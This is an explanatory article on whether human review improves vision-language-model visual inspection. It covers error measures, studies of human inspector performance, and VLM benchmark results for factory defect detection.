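# When human review improves visual inspection by vision-language models

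## Visual inspection and the measures of its accuracy

Visual inspection means looking at an object, or a picture of it, to decide whether it has a fault. Manufacturers use it to keep defective products from reaching the next stage of assembly or the customer. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, lists airport baggage screening, aircraft maintenance and medicine among the other fields that depend on it. For most of the twentieth century, people did nearly all of this work by eye. Cameras and software now do a good deal of it, and some of the newest software accepts a picture and a question in plain English and writes an answer.

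### Three inspection jobs

At a Siemens electronics factory, workers compare each product with a reference picture of a faultless one and look for components that are missing, wrong or faulty. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) recreated this task in an experiment reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 product images and spent about five seconds on each image. Workers also saw a quality score from 0 to 100 for each image, produced by an AI system that was not a vision-language model.

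Zhang, Xu and Pan (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models*, list the kinds of visual fault that video-game testers look for, such as textures that have failed to load, objects that poke through walls, misplaced shadows and overlapping menu buttons. Traditionally, testers work through a plan by hand and report what they find. After the developers fix the faults, the testers check that the fixes have broken nothing else. Much of the difficulty comes from the amount of material. Lu, Senchenko and Sayle (2026), in *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?*, had 19,738 still frames to check from 41 hours of gameplay video.

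US standards require an inspection of every public highway bridge longer than 20 feet at least once every two years (Varghese, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *BridgeEQA*). Certified inspectors rate the deck, superstructure and substructure from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), and experts typically agree to within a point. To count errors on this scale, one must first decide which ratings count as "faulty", and the usual standard for a correct rating is another inspector's rating.

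Inspections can miss a visible defect for years, as happened on the Interstate 40 bridge over the Mississippi. In May 2021 inspectors found a steel girder fractured through most of its section, and the bridge closed for three months for a $10 million repair. The fracture was visible in images from 2016, according to ENR's *Analysis Traces Mississippi River Bridge Beam Crack to Fabrication* (2021), yet several annual inspections had failed to report it. It also appeared in drone video that a contractor shot in May 2019 while inspecting the cables and upper part of the bridge, as the head of the Arkansas transport department acknowledged in AASHTO Journal's *Arkansas, Tennessee Tackling Emergency I-40 Bridge Repairs*.

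### Vision-language models and older detectors

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini models, and some papers call such models "multimodal large language models". Until now, factories have used detectors that engineers typically train on many pictures of defect-free products, so that the detectors flag anything that looks different. As Jiang, Li and colleagues explain in *MMAD* (2024), such a detector performs only the task it was trained for, and engineers must retrain or redevelop it when the production line changes. A detector trained on structural faults, such as scratches and dents, also does badly on logical faults, where a part is missing or misplaced but none looks damaged.

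With a VLM, the engineer writes instructions instead. *MMR-AD* (Yao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical set. The prompt tells the model that it is a professional industrial inspector and supplies two pictures, the first showing a normal sample. The model must compare them, reason about any differences, and then answer yes or no, with the coordinates and type of each defect. To inspect a different product, the engineer changes the reference picture and perhaps a few words. Yao and colleagues call the goal "general anomaly detection", which means finding faults in kinds of product the model has never trained on. In practice, the line between instructing a model and training one is less clear, since they judged off-the-shelf VLMs too weak and trained one further on inspection images.

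A company with a VLM can organize inspection in several ways. In manual inspection, a person judges every item without AI help. In AI-only inspection, the model's verdict is final. In human review, a person sees the model's verdict on some or all items and can change it. Zhang and colleagues describe an AI-assisted routine of this last kind, in which GPT-4o examines screenshots and drafts a list of visual defects. Testers then check the list and use the time saved on harder problems, such as faulty game physics.

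A person who reviews a model's verdicts can correct its mistakes but can also change a right verdict to a wrong one. Finding out whether review raises or lowers accuracy therefore requires measurement, and the answer depends a good deal on the measure used.

### Counting errors on 10,000 parts

If 100 parts in a batch of 10,000 are faulty, the defect rate, which psychologists call "prevalence", is 1%. A rather lenient inspector might reject 80 of the faulty parts and 198 of the 9,900 sound ones.

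The 20 faulty parts that get through are misses, and the 198 sound parts in the reject bin are false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of faulty parts that the inspector catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Machine-learning papers usually call this "recall", and Senoner and colleagues call it "defect detection rate". Precision is the share of rejected parts that are faulty, here 80 out of 278, or 29%. It is this low even though the inspector passed 98% of the sound parts.

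Plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The inspector judged 80 faulty and 9,702 sound parts correctly, for an accuracy of 97.8%. Passing every part without inspection would get all 9,900 sound parts right and score higher, at 99%, even though it would catch no faults and the inspector catches four in five.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of faulty parts caught and the share of sound parts passed. An inspector who passes everything catches 0% of the faulty parts and passes 100% of the sound ones, for a score of 50%, no better than tossing a coin for each part. The lenient inspector scores 89%, the average of 80% and 98%. The table also includes a stricter inspector, who catches 95 of the faulty parts but rejects 990 sound ones.

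| | Faulty parts caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Accuracy | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | none rejected | 50.0% |
| Lenient inspector | 80 | 198 | 97.8% | 29% | 89.0% |
| Strict inspector | 95 | 990 | 90.1% | 9% | 92.5% |

Precision changes with the defect rate even when the inspector's behaviour stays the same. If 1,000 of the 10,000 parts were faulty, the lenient inspector would catch 800 and raise 180 false alarms, and precision would rise from 29% to 82%. Defects can be far more common in test collections. In the image set that Yao and colleagues assembled, 98,915 of 127,137 pictures show a defect, about 78%. The lenient inspector's precision would exceed 99% at that rate, a figure that would mislead a buyer whose line has a 1% defect rate.

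Sensitivity and balanced accuracy do not automatically change with the defect rate, which is the main reason to prefer them for comparing results across test sets. They can still change if the inspector's behaviour changes, and See and colleagues list the defect rate among the factors that affect how well people inspect.

### What a miss costs

Accuracy favours the lenient inspector, while balanced accuracy favours the strict one. Deciding which inspector is better also requires knowing how serious each kind of error is, which the table doesn't show. As See and colleagues point out, a miss lets a faulty product reach the customer, while a false alarm adds production costs and waste. There is no reason for these two errors to be equally serious.

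The standard way to bring them in is expected cost, which Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends over the usual scores. For a batch of parts the sum is short:

total cost = misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

A false alarm might cost $1, because somebody has to look at the part again. If a miss costs $20, the lenient inspector's errors cost 20 × $20 + 198 × $1 = $598, and the strict inspector's cost $1,090. If a miss costs $100, the lenient inspector's errors cost $2,198 and the strict inspector's cost $1,490. The two totals are equal when a miss costs about $53. If a miss costs $2, the lenient inspector's errors cost $238 but passing everything costs $200, so the factory would do better with no inspection.

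Ferrer also shows that accuracy and balanced accuracy are themselves expected costs, with fixed weights for each type of error. Accuracy weights a miss and a false alarm equally. Balanced accuracy gives more weight to errors on the rarer class, so one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms at a 1% defect rate, and as much as nine at a 10% defect rate. Few people who report balanced accuracy have a ratio of 99 to 1 in mind. That ratio is far too high for a cosmetic scratch on a cheap casing and probably far too low for a cracked bridge girder.

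The same conflict occurs in real data. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compared two automated judges that detect safety violations in language model output, using 1,000 examples, 83 of them violations. Judge A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B missed 36 and raised 69. Judge B therefore had higher accuracy than Judge A (90% against 85%) but lower balanced accuracy (75% against 81%).

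Collot and colleagues conclude that Judge A is better. This is sound for their purpose, because they want to compare how often different models misbehave, and balanced accuracy tracks how faithfully a judge preserves those differences. On an inspection line, the choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. Judge B makes 16 more misses but 64 fewer false alarms than Judge A, so it is the better choice wherever a miss is less than four times as bad as a false alarm. Calling one judge "more accurate" therefore means little without specifying the measure or the relative harm of the two errors.

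### Augmentation and synergy

Even with the measure fixed, the claim that AI improves inspection can mean two different things, which *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls augmentation and synergy. Augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. Some papers call synergy "complementarity".

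A hypothetical example shows how much the two can differ. Two factories each inspect a batch of 10,000 parts, 100 of which are faulty. For simplicity, every arrangement raises the same number of false alarms, so the arrangements differ only in how many faulty parts they catch.

| Faulty parts caught (of 100) | North factory | South factory |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70 | 70 |
| Person reviewing the model's verdicts | 82 | 82 |
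| Model alone | 92 | 74 |

A researcher who tests people only with and without the model will find that AI assistance raised detection from 70% to 82% in both factories. These results, in the first two rows of the table, don't show whether human review improves on the model alone. Human review is justified in the South factory, where it catches eight more faults than the model does by itself, but in the North factory the reviewers discard ten faults that the model had caught.

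Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment from before mid-2023 in which something like both cases occurred. The AI was 73% accurate on both tasks. People who scored 55% alone at spotting fake hotel reviews reached only 69% with its help, while people who scored 81% alone at classifying birds reached 90%.

The third row is usually missing. By October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) had gathered 1,955 measured effects of giving people generative AI, the broad family that includes VLMs. Only 171 of them, about 9%, came with a score for the AI working alone. The other 91% can show whether there was augmentation, but not whether there was synergy.

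Augmentation is still worth measuring where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A person will make the decision anyway, so the only open question is whether to give that person a model. US bridge inspection, which uses certified inspectors, looks like such a case. But on a factory line where nobody is obliged to keep a reviewer, it isn't enough for a person with a model to do better than a person alone, because the company could let the model decide and save the reviewer's wages.

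Synergy, like accuracy, depends on what one counts. Vaccaro and colleagues note in their 2024 review that keeping a person in the process may be worthwhile even when the AI does better on average, if the person prevents rare and very expensive errors. Suppose the eight faults the North factory's model misses are all cracked brake parts, and the reviewers catch every one of them but let through 18 parts with scratched paint. Review would then reduce the number of faults caught, but it could easily be the factory's best arrangement by cost.

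## How human inspectors find and miss faults

How often reviewers would catch those cracked brake parts depends on how people inspect. An inspector first looks over the item for anything odd and then judges whether the odd thing counts as a fault. Colin Drury, an engineer who has modelled industrial inspection since the 1970s, calls these two steps search and decision. An inspector can miss a crack during search by never looking at it, or during decision by mistaking it for a scratch.

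### Search and decision

People see fine detail only in a small area around the point they are looking at, which researchers call the visual lobe. The lobe is smaller when the fault is faint or the background is cluttered. Inspectors shift their gaze about three times a second and rarely follow a simple path, according to Drury and Watson (2002), in *Good Practices in Visual Inspection*. On circuit boards their gaze seems to wander at random, while on aircraft structures it is partly orderly. A formula that assumes purely random search still predicts their results well. Kee (2017), in *Survey of Visual Search Performance Models to Evaluate Accuracy and Speed*, traces it to a 1960 paper by Krendel and Wodinsky:

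chance of finding the fault = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Here t is the viewing time and T is the average time needed to find the fault, which depends on the size of the item and of the lobe:

T = (length of a glance × area of the item) ÷ (area of the lobe × chance of noticing a fault inside it)

Suppose a picture measures 300 square centimetres, the lobe covers 20, and the inspector notices half of the faults that fall inside it. Each glance has a 1 in 15 chance of covering the fault, and so a 1 in 30 chance of the inspector noticing it. The average search takes 30 glances, or 10 seconds at three glances a second.

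| Viewing time | Chance of finding the fault | Chance of finding it and judging it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 39% | 33% |
| 10 seconds | 63% | 54% |
| 20 seconds | 86% | 73% |
| 40 seconds | 98% | 83% |

The last column assumes that the inspector recognises 85% of the faults they find, so extra time can't raise detection above 85%. Extra time also helps less as the search goes on. Going from 5 to 10 seconds adds 24 percentage points to the chance of finding the fault, but going from 20 to 40 seconds adds only 12. An inspector who searched systematically would do somewhat better at first, because 15 glances that don't overlap cover the whole picture in five seconds and reveal the fault half the time.

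In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger fitted a model with separate search and decision steps to data from 416 airport screeners, who each judged 40 X-ray images of bags. The model explained about 80% of the variation in how detections built up over time. Many curves that rise and level off would fit such data, so the good fit is only weak evidence that search and decision are separate steps.

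Recordings of inspectors at work provide better evidence. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) describes a test in which 12 airline inspectors looked for small cracks beside the rivets on metal panels. Researchers watched the recordings to see what each inspector did at each rivet. If the inspector stopped and moved the flashlight or their head for a better view, the researchers assumed that the inspector had noticed something during the search and moved on to the decision.

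The eleven inspectors with usable recordings stopped at only 44% to 69% of the cracked rivets. When they did stop, they reported the crack about 84% of the time on average, and three of them reported it every time. Search was the weaker step for nearly all of them. The method may exaggerate this, since an inspector who noticed a crack but dismissed it at a glance would count as never having found it. One inspector was poor at both steps, stopping at 49% of the cracked rivets and reporting 44% of those, or about a fifth of the total.

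### Too little time and fading attention

The formula implies that hurried inspectors miss more faults, and experiments support this. Drury and Watson describe a 1976 study by Schmidt, Schmidt and Jarabek in which people inspected metal castings at four speeds, all under a second per casting. With more time, they caught more faults but also raised more false alarms, because a longer look gives an inspector more chances both to find a crack and to mistake a harmless mark for a fault.

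The link between time spent and faults found was less clear among the airline inspectors. One of their jobs was to check 98 tie-clips, small fittings in the roof of a Boeing 737's fuselage, 24 of which had cracks. Inspectors who worked slowly across all the jobs tended to find more of the cracked clips (a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly). Time spent on the tie-clip job itself had a weaker link, which could have been due to chance. The three inspectors who found the most cracked clips also had the most recent practice on 737s, so practice may explain their results better than working slowly does.

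Attention also fades over time. During the Second World War, trained observers on anti-submarine aircraft reported fewer contacts as their watch went on, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the decline in the laboratory. About half of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes. Drury and Watson collected results from more realistic settings because laboratory volunteers usually work alone on an abstract task, whereas inspectors know their work and talk to colleagues.

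| Task | People and duration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken carcasses on a processing line | 2 experienced inspectors, 85 minutes | Caught 67% at the start, 70% after 25 minutes and 57% at the end |
| Rubber car seals, about 1% faulty | 10 experienced inspectors, 30 minutes | Detection fell 27% from the first 15 minutes to the second |
| Weeds seen from a slow helicopter | 10 farmers, half-day sessions | Caught about 90% in the morning and 54% in the afternoon |
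| Aircraft rivets, about 1 crack per 7 rivets | 45 inspectors, about 4 hours | No significant difference between halves |
| Aircraft rivets, about 1 crack per 150 rivets | 12 inspectors, 30 or 90 minutes | Caught over 99%, with no difference between durations |

The rivet inspectors used an electronic probe instead of their eyes, and in the four-hour test they took breaks whenever they wanted. Either could explain why their performance didn't decline. In the other three studies, nobody counted false alarms, so the declines could mean that people saw less or that they became more reluctant to report what they saw.

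This evidence doesn't settle how long an inspector should work without a break. Drury and Watson suggest 20 to 30 minutes where errors have very serious consequences, though they acknowledge that the data don't establish an exact limit. See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours.

### Rare faults

The Siemens workers had enough time for about ten seconds per image but spent about five. Every inspector has to decide when to give up on an item that looks sound, and it can be sensible to give up sooner when faults are rare. If the aim is simply to make the most money, the search formula gives the best moment to stop:

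best stopping time = T × ln(value of catching a fault × defect rate ÷ (cost of a second's work × T))

In the example above, T is 10 seconds. Suppose that catching a fault is worth $50 and a second of the inspector's time costs one cent. At a defect rate of 10%, the inspector should look for 39 seconds, which finds 98% of the faults. At 1%, the best time drops to 16 seconds, which finds 80%. At 0.2%, the inspector should not look at all. Drury and Watson report that people doing inspection tasks choose their stopping times in roughly this way.

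People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. At the lowest rate, they gave up in less time than they took, on average, to find a tool.

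Some of these misses might happen because a person who has pressed "no" a hundred times presses it again before thinking. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that the effect nearly vanished when people could take back their last answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used images closer to real baggage and found that many misses remained even when people could correct themselves.

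Giving up early only partly explains why people miss rare targets. In *Varying Target Prevalence Reveals Two Dissociable Decision Criteria in Visual Search* (2010), Wolfe and Van Wert put a target in 98% of the pictures. People raised more false alarms and searched the few empty pictures for much longer. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that the defect rate changes how long people search and how much evidence they want before they call something a target, but not their underlying ability to tell targets from other objects. This fits an earlier result from Wolfe's group, in which short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep catching rare ones afterwards.

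Professionals also miss more faults when faults are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The defect rate was probably not the only cause, because only in the clinic did a false alarm mean calling back a healthy woman. Even so, the result is a warning about any system in which a model filters items first, since filtering changes the defect rate that the human reviewer sees.

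### Second faults and unclear limits

The airline inspectors also examined the rest of the 737. A 4.5-inch crack had broken one frame in two, and all 12 inspectors reported it. Only three reported another clearly visible crack, 0.7 inches long, about five inches above it. Four reported a crack in the backup attachment at the bottom of the same frame.

Some inspectors had probably stopped looking on purpose. One moved on, remarking that mechanics would have to splice the entire frame anyway. Kee notes that in laboratory searches for several targets, people find the later ones sooner than the random-search formula predicts. This suggests that the main danger is stopping after the first find, not difficulty finding the rest. Stopping early hardly matters for a cheap part, because one fault is enough to scrap it, but on an aircraft or a bridge, the repair crew may fix only the faults the inspector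 listed.

An inspector who finds every mark must still know which ones are acceptable. Judi See, a human-factors researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, gives an example from nuclear weapons parts in her slides *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014). A piece of foil may have a small fold at its edge, but a larger fold is a reason to reject it. Inspectors who work from memory will apply different limits.

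One remedy is a limit sample, a borderline example kept next to the work so the inspector can compare the two. Drury and Watson cite a 1969 book by Harris and Chaney, who found that limit samples for solder joints improved inspectors' consistency by 100% on near-borderline cases.

Inspectors also differ in how sure they want to be before they report a fault. On the rivet panels, one inspector reported 73 of the 117 cracks and raised 40 false alarms at the 382 sound places. Another reported 69 cracks with only two false alarms. The first inspector found only four more cracks but was much readier to report a doubtful mark. All the inspectors said they would want an electronic check or similar test before anyone made a repair, so reporting doubtful marks is less wasteful than it sounds.

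### Error rates and disagreement among working inspectors

The 20% to 30% error rate often cited for human inspectors is best treated as a rule of thumb. See and colleagues give this range as typical for complex inspection tasks and credit it to a 1975 book by Drury and Fox, but they do not name an experiment behind it. Drury and Watson describe the book as one of two that brought earlier research to practitioners, and in her slides See says only that error rates of 20% to 30% are "common" in studies since the 1950s. Errors include false alarms, so the range is not the share of defects that inspectors miss, although writers on inspection often present it that way.

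Measured results vary much more. See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports the largest of the three tests below, in which 82 working inspectors examined 140 nuclear weapons parts for eight kinds of defect. The other two tests used the airline inspectors. The rivet row leaves out one inspector who mostly marked rivets without saying how many cracks each had.

| Task | Inspectors | Faults missed | False alarms, as a share of sound items |
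|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons parts | 82 | 15% on average | 35% on average |
| Cracked tie-clips in a Boeing 737 | 11 | 30% on average (12% to 50%) | 4% on average (1% to 16%) |
| Small cracks beside rivets | 11 | 52% on average (34% to 81%) | 3% on average (0.5% to 10%) |

Many of the cracks in the aircraft tests were smaller than those airlines count on finding when they plan inspections, so these figures do not mean that airliners fly with half of their dangerous cracks undetected. But the tests may overstate how well inspectors normally perform, because about a quarter of the tie-clips had cracks, far more than an inspector would usually see, and Wolfe's results suggest that people miss more faults when faults are rare.

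See and colleagues write that misses are usually much more frequent than false alarms. The weapons inspectors had more false alarms than misses. They rejected more than a third of the good parts, a scrap rate that See remarks is unusually high. Their balanced accuracy was 75%, which does not show this imbalance.

It is hard to identify the best inspectors and give them the hardest work. The inspector who found the most cracks on the rivet panels (77) found the fewest flaws on the aircraft itself, 10 out of 64. The one who did worst on the panels tied for best on the aircraft, with 34. The Federal Aviation Administration report offers explanations for both results: the first inspector disliked awkward postures and tended to inspect the aircraft from too far away, while the second probably expected cracks to look different from those on the panels. Aptitude tests have not helped much either.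 See and colleagues report that researchers who studied more than 1,000 airport screeners found no test or group of tests that explained more than 4% of the variation in their accuracy.

Inspectors also disagreed about individual flaws. Of the 64 listed for the aircraft, 13 were each reported by only one inspector, and the broken frame was the only one that all 12 reported. The list leaves out any crack that everybody missed.

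Such disagreement makes a second opinion attractive, especially on items the first inspector was unsure about. See sent the weapons parts with low confidence ratings to another inspector. This was neither an effective nor an efficient way to raise accuracy, although early data had suggested it might help. One likely reason is that an inspector who never looked at a crack has no reason to feel unsure about the part.

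### Context and unfamiliar faults

People do have an advantage over a detector built for one kind of fault. Drury and Watson write that visual inspection is meant to find "literally any deviation from a correct structure", if the deviation is fairly large. They are describing the technique, not reporting an experimental result, but the aircraft test gives the claim some support. Written instructions pointed to a typical crack in only two places. The inspectors found the other flaws on the list, including a popped rivet, using general instructions and their own knowledge of aircraft.

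Many inspectors who found a crack on one side of the aircraft predicted, correctly, that the matching part on the other side would be cracked too. In two such pairs, everyone who found one crack found the other. Most of the inspectors knew these as common trouble spots, but one found a pair while inspecting an area of the 737 for the first time.

Written instructions helped the inspectors who used them. A long crack in a bulkhead was partly hidden behind other parts, and only five of the 12 inspectors reported it, although the instructions included a drawing of its location. One of the five said the drawing made them look more closely. Others had glanced at their instructions at the start and put them aside.

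The evidence is less encouraging on whether inspectors can recognise a kind of fault they have never seen before. The inspector who did well on the aircraft failed on the panels, apparently because the cracks there looked unfamiliar. Airport screeners also seem to depend on examples. Those who had practised on many images of hidden bombs took 5.7 seconds on average to spot one, compared with 9.1 seconds for those who had not, and Ghylin and colleagues attribute the improvement to remembering more examples.

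Knowing what to expect can even cause inspectors to miss faults. One airline inspector was so sure of finding a crack at a particular spot that they fetched a magnifying glass to look for it, and missed a plainly visible 1.5-inch crack three inches above.

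## How a vision-language model inspects an image, and how accurately

A vision-language model processes every part of an image at once, whereas the airline inspectors moved their gaze around each item. It also processes the thousandth item the same way as the first, so it never misses a crack because of boredom or lack of time. It still misses many cracks, often because information about them is lost between the image and the model's written answer.

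### From picture to verdict

A typical VLM has three parts: an image encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. The software cuts the picture into small square patches. The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its appearance and how it fits with the patches around it. The connecting network converts the features into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the picture and text as one long sequence of tokens, each a piece of picture or a piece of a word, and writes its answer one text token at a time.

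The size of the patches limits how much detail the model receives. *AD-Copilot* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLM for factory inspection that accepts images of up to 2,800 by 2,800 pixels and divides them into a grid of 100 by 100 patches, each 28 by 28 pixels. A scratch three pixels wide running straight across a patch fills about 11% of it. If the software shrinks the image to a quarter of its width to save computation, the scratch becomes less than a pixel wide and may vanish before the model receives it.

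The text part of the sequence specifies what the model should check. It can describe an item without defects in words or refer to a picture of one. *REALITYBENCH* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) uses written specifications to test whether VLMs can check the photos that tradespeople take to document their work. One specification, for solar panels, requires a tape measure standing upright between the roof and the panel, with a legible number where the panel's frame crosses it. The model must state whether the photo is adequate, then report the number and whether the tape leans.

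The order of the answer could matter, because a model chooses each word based on the words before it. A model that gives its verdict first might then make up a reason to fit. Perrault and colleagues tested this by having nine models inspect 150 pictures again, with the verdict last or with no verdict. For seven of the models, the number of defects reported hardly changed. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reported a defect in 125 pictures when the verdict came first, and in only 66 when the prompt didn't ask for a verdict.

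Text can also draw a VLM's attention away from the image. Peng, Huang and Choi (2026), in *EAGLE*, cite earlier findings that VLMs may give text up to nine times as much attention as the image, where attention is the weight each token carries when the model computes the next word. They also found that VLMs put more attention on the damaged area when they judged a faulty item correctly than when they missed the fault. These misses look rather like the search failures of human inspectors, although a conspicuous flaw might both attract more attention and be easier to judge.

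### Why a reference picture may not help

A human inspector can compare a product with a faultless sample by looking back and forth between them. Most VLMs encode the two pictures separately, and the language model compares them only afterwards. By then the features are suited to matching pictures with words, so the model in effect compares two descriptions. A hole in a metal disc changes the description, but a hairline scratch may leave both pictures described as something like "a smooth metal disc".

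AD-Copilot adds a comparison encoder that processes the two pictures before they reach the language model. The encoder takes their features at the finest level, before the model merges neighbouring patches, and relates the patches of one picture to those of the other. It then compresses the differences into 100 extra tokens. The language model receives these tokens along with the unchanged ordinary features of both pictures, so it should keep its general abilities.

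Jiang and colleagues first trained the comparison encoder on about 30,000 descriptions of differences between paired pictures, mostly from outside industry. They then trained the model on factory pictures, each paired with a picture of a flawless example. Finally, they rewarded the model for choosing the right answer and for drawing a box that overlapped the actual flaw. The factory pictures cover 327 categories, none of which appears in the test described next.

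### The MMAD test

MMAD, a 2024 benchmark with the same lead author, contains 8,366 pictures of 38 kinds of product. According to Yao and colleagues, about 61% of the pictures show a fault. The multiple-choice questions cover seven tasks. One is to judge whether the product is faulty, four are about the fault, and two are about the product itself. In the standard set-up, the model also gets one randomly chosen picture of a fault-free product.

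The version of AD-Copilot that reasons before it answers scored 82.3% on average, compared with 78.7% for ordinary people and 86.7% for experts. The table gives the results by task, with GPT-4o as an example of a general-purpose model.

| Task | GPT-4o | AD-Copilot | Ordinary people | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a fault? | 68.6% | 74.0% | 86.9% | 95.2% |
| What type of fault is it? | 65.8% | 74.3% | 66.3% | 75.0% |
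| Where is it? | 55.6% | 76.4% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| What does it look like? | 73.2% | 84.9% | 71.3% | 83.3% |
| Analysis of the fault | 83.4% | 86.9% | 81.5% | 94.2% |
| What is the product? | 95.0% | 91.9% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Analysis of the product | 82.8% | 87.7% | 69.7% | 80.4% |
| Average | 74.9% | 82.3% | 78.7% | 86.7% |

AD-Copilot beats ordinary people on average because it does better on product knowledge and on describing faults. But it is worse at detecting whether there is a fault at all, which matters most on an inspection line. Its balanced accuracy on that task is 13 points below that of ordinary people and 21 below that of experts. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the gap and conclude that such models can assist human inspectors but not yet replace them.

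The human scores are probably based on few answers. The experts' 95.24% on the first task matches 20 correct answers out of 21, and their 92.31% on the third matches 12 out of 13. All the other human scores could also have come from about 110 questions or fewer. Ordinary people beat the experts at naming the product, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little. The 21-point gap in fault detection is harder to attribute to chance.

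The training also helped least with fault detection, where the gap is widest. AD-Copilot's average was ten points above the 72.2% of its starting point, an open model called Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but fault detection rose by only three points, from 71.1% to 74.0%. Most of the ten-point gain came from the training data, since the same training without the comparison encoder brought the average to 80.5%. The encoder mattered more for fault detection. Without it, F1, a score that combines sensitivity and precision, fell slightly from 72.5 to 71.7, while with it F1 rose to 74.2.

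When Jiang and colleagues removed the reference picture, AD-Copilot's average fell three points, to 79.2%, but its F1 for fault detection fell by about half, from 74.2 to 36.4. The average alone therefore understates how much the reference picture matters.

Reasoning at length doesn't reliably help with fault detection either. ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL scored 65.3% on this task when it answered directly and 55.9% when it reasoned first. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 68.7% to 56.3%. AD-Copilot, whose training rewarded correct answers about factory pictures, scored about the same either way.

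Multiple choice makes some of the tasks easier than real inspection. On MMAD, a model locates a flaw by choosing from a few phrases, and AD-Copilot chooses correctly 76% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues asked it to draw a box around the flaw instead, the box overlapped the true area by at least half only 21% of the time. The best general-purpose model in that test, InternVL3.5-8B, reached that overlap 13% of the time.

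### Missing faults or flagging everything

Yao and colleagues asked the models for the plain yes or no that an inspection line needs, and for a box around each flaw. They used several public image sets, including MVTec-AD and VisA, the two that most work in this field relies on. The last two rows of the table show detectors of an older type, which had trained on pictures of flawless examples of every product in the test.

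| | MVTec-AD: sensitivity | MVTec-AD: precision | VisA: sensitivity | VisA: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 79% | 95% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 79% | 97% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71% | 92% | 50% | 77% |
| Anomaly-R1, a VLM trained for inspection | 92% | 93% | 72% | 83% |
| PatchCore | 98% | 95% | 80% | 91% |
| HGAD | 96% | 98% | 92% | 92% |

GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B have almost the same plain accuracy on VisA, 65.8% and 65.9%, but make opposite errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misses half of the faulty items. GPT-5 misses about one in 20 but, judging from its precision and accuracy, also flags roughly 70% of the sound ones. On the batch of 10,000 parts with a 1% defect rate, that would mean about 7,000 false alarms to catch 95 faults. A factory could hardly use such a model alone, and a reviewer checking its flags would have to look at most of the batch.

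The older detectors did better, but they had two advantages over the VLMs. Yao and colleagues set each detector's threshold to the value that gave its best result, and the detectors had already been trained on the products. Anomaly-R1 is the fairer comparison with GPT-5, because it was trained on factory images but not on any from the image set used in the test. Its precision was much higher than GPT-5's, which shows that a VLM can learn something about faults in general.

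Results for another specially trained VLM, Anomaly-LR, support this. *Industrial Anomaly Detection via Defect-Grounded Reasoning in Visual Latent Space* (2026) reports that the model, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), averaged 82.2% balanced accuracy over six image sets it was not trained on. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 72.7% and GPT-4o 65.3%.

### Pairing the model with a specialist detector

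Older detectors are better at detecting faults and VLMs are better at describing them, so it makes sense to combine the two. EAGLE does this without training the VLM. Its detector, PatchCore, stores features from many image patches of fault-free products. For a new picture, PatchCore measures how far each patch is from the most similar stored one, and the largest distance becomes the picture's score. EAGLE fits a curve to the scores of fault-free pictures and sets the threshold so that about 2% of them would exceed it.

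The VLM then receives a sentence stating whether the detector predicts a normal or an abnormal item. If the score is above the threshold, the VLM also gets a copy of the picture with red boxes around the suspicious areas. When the score is above the threshold but still within the range seen in normal items, EAGLE increases the weight of the picture in the VLM's middle layers, so that a mistaken sentence from the detector has less influence.

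Peng and colleagues report balanced accuracy of up to 94.4% on MVTec-AD and, with a different VLM, up to 88.1% on VisA. The important comparison is with the detector alone. The table also includes a third image set, RAD.

| | MVTec-AD | VisA | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore alone | 92.1% | 88.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone | 85.9% | 76.0% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with PatchCore | 94.4% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
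| LLaVA-1.5-7B alone | 61.6% | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with PatchCore | 93.0% | 88.1% | 94.6% |

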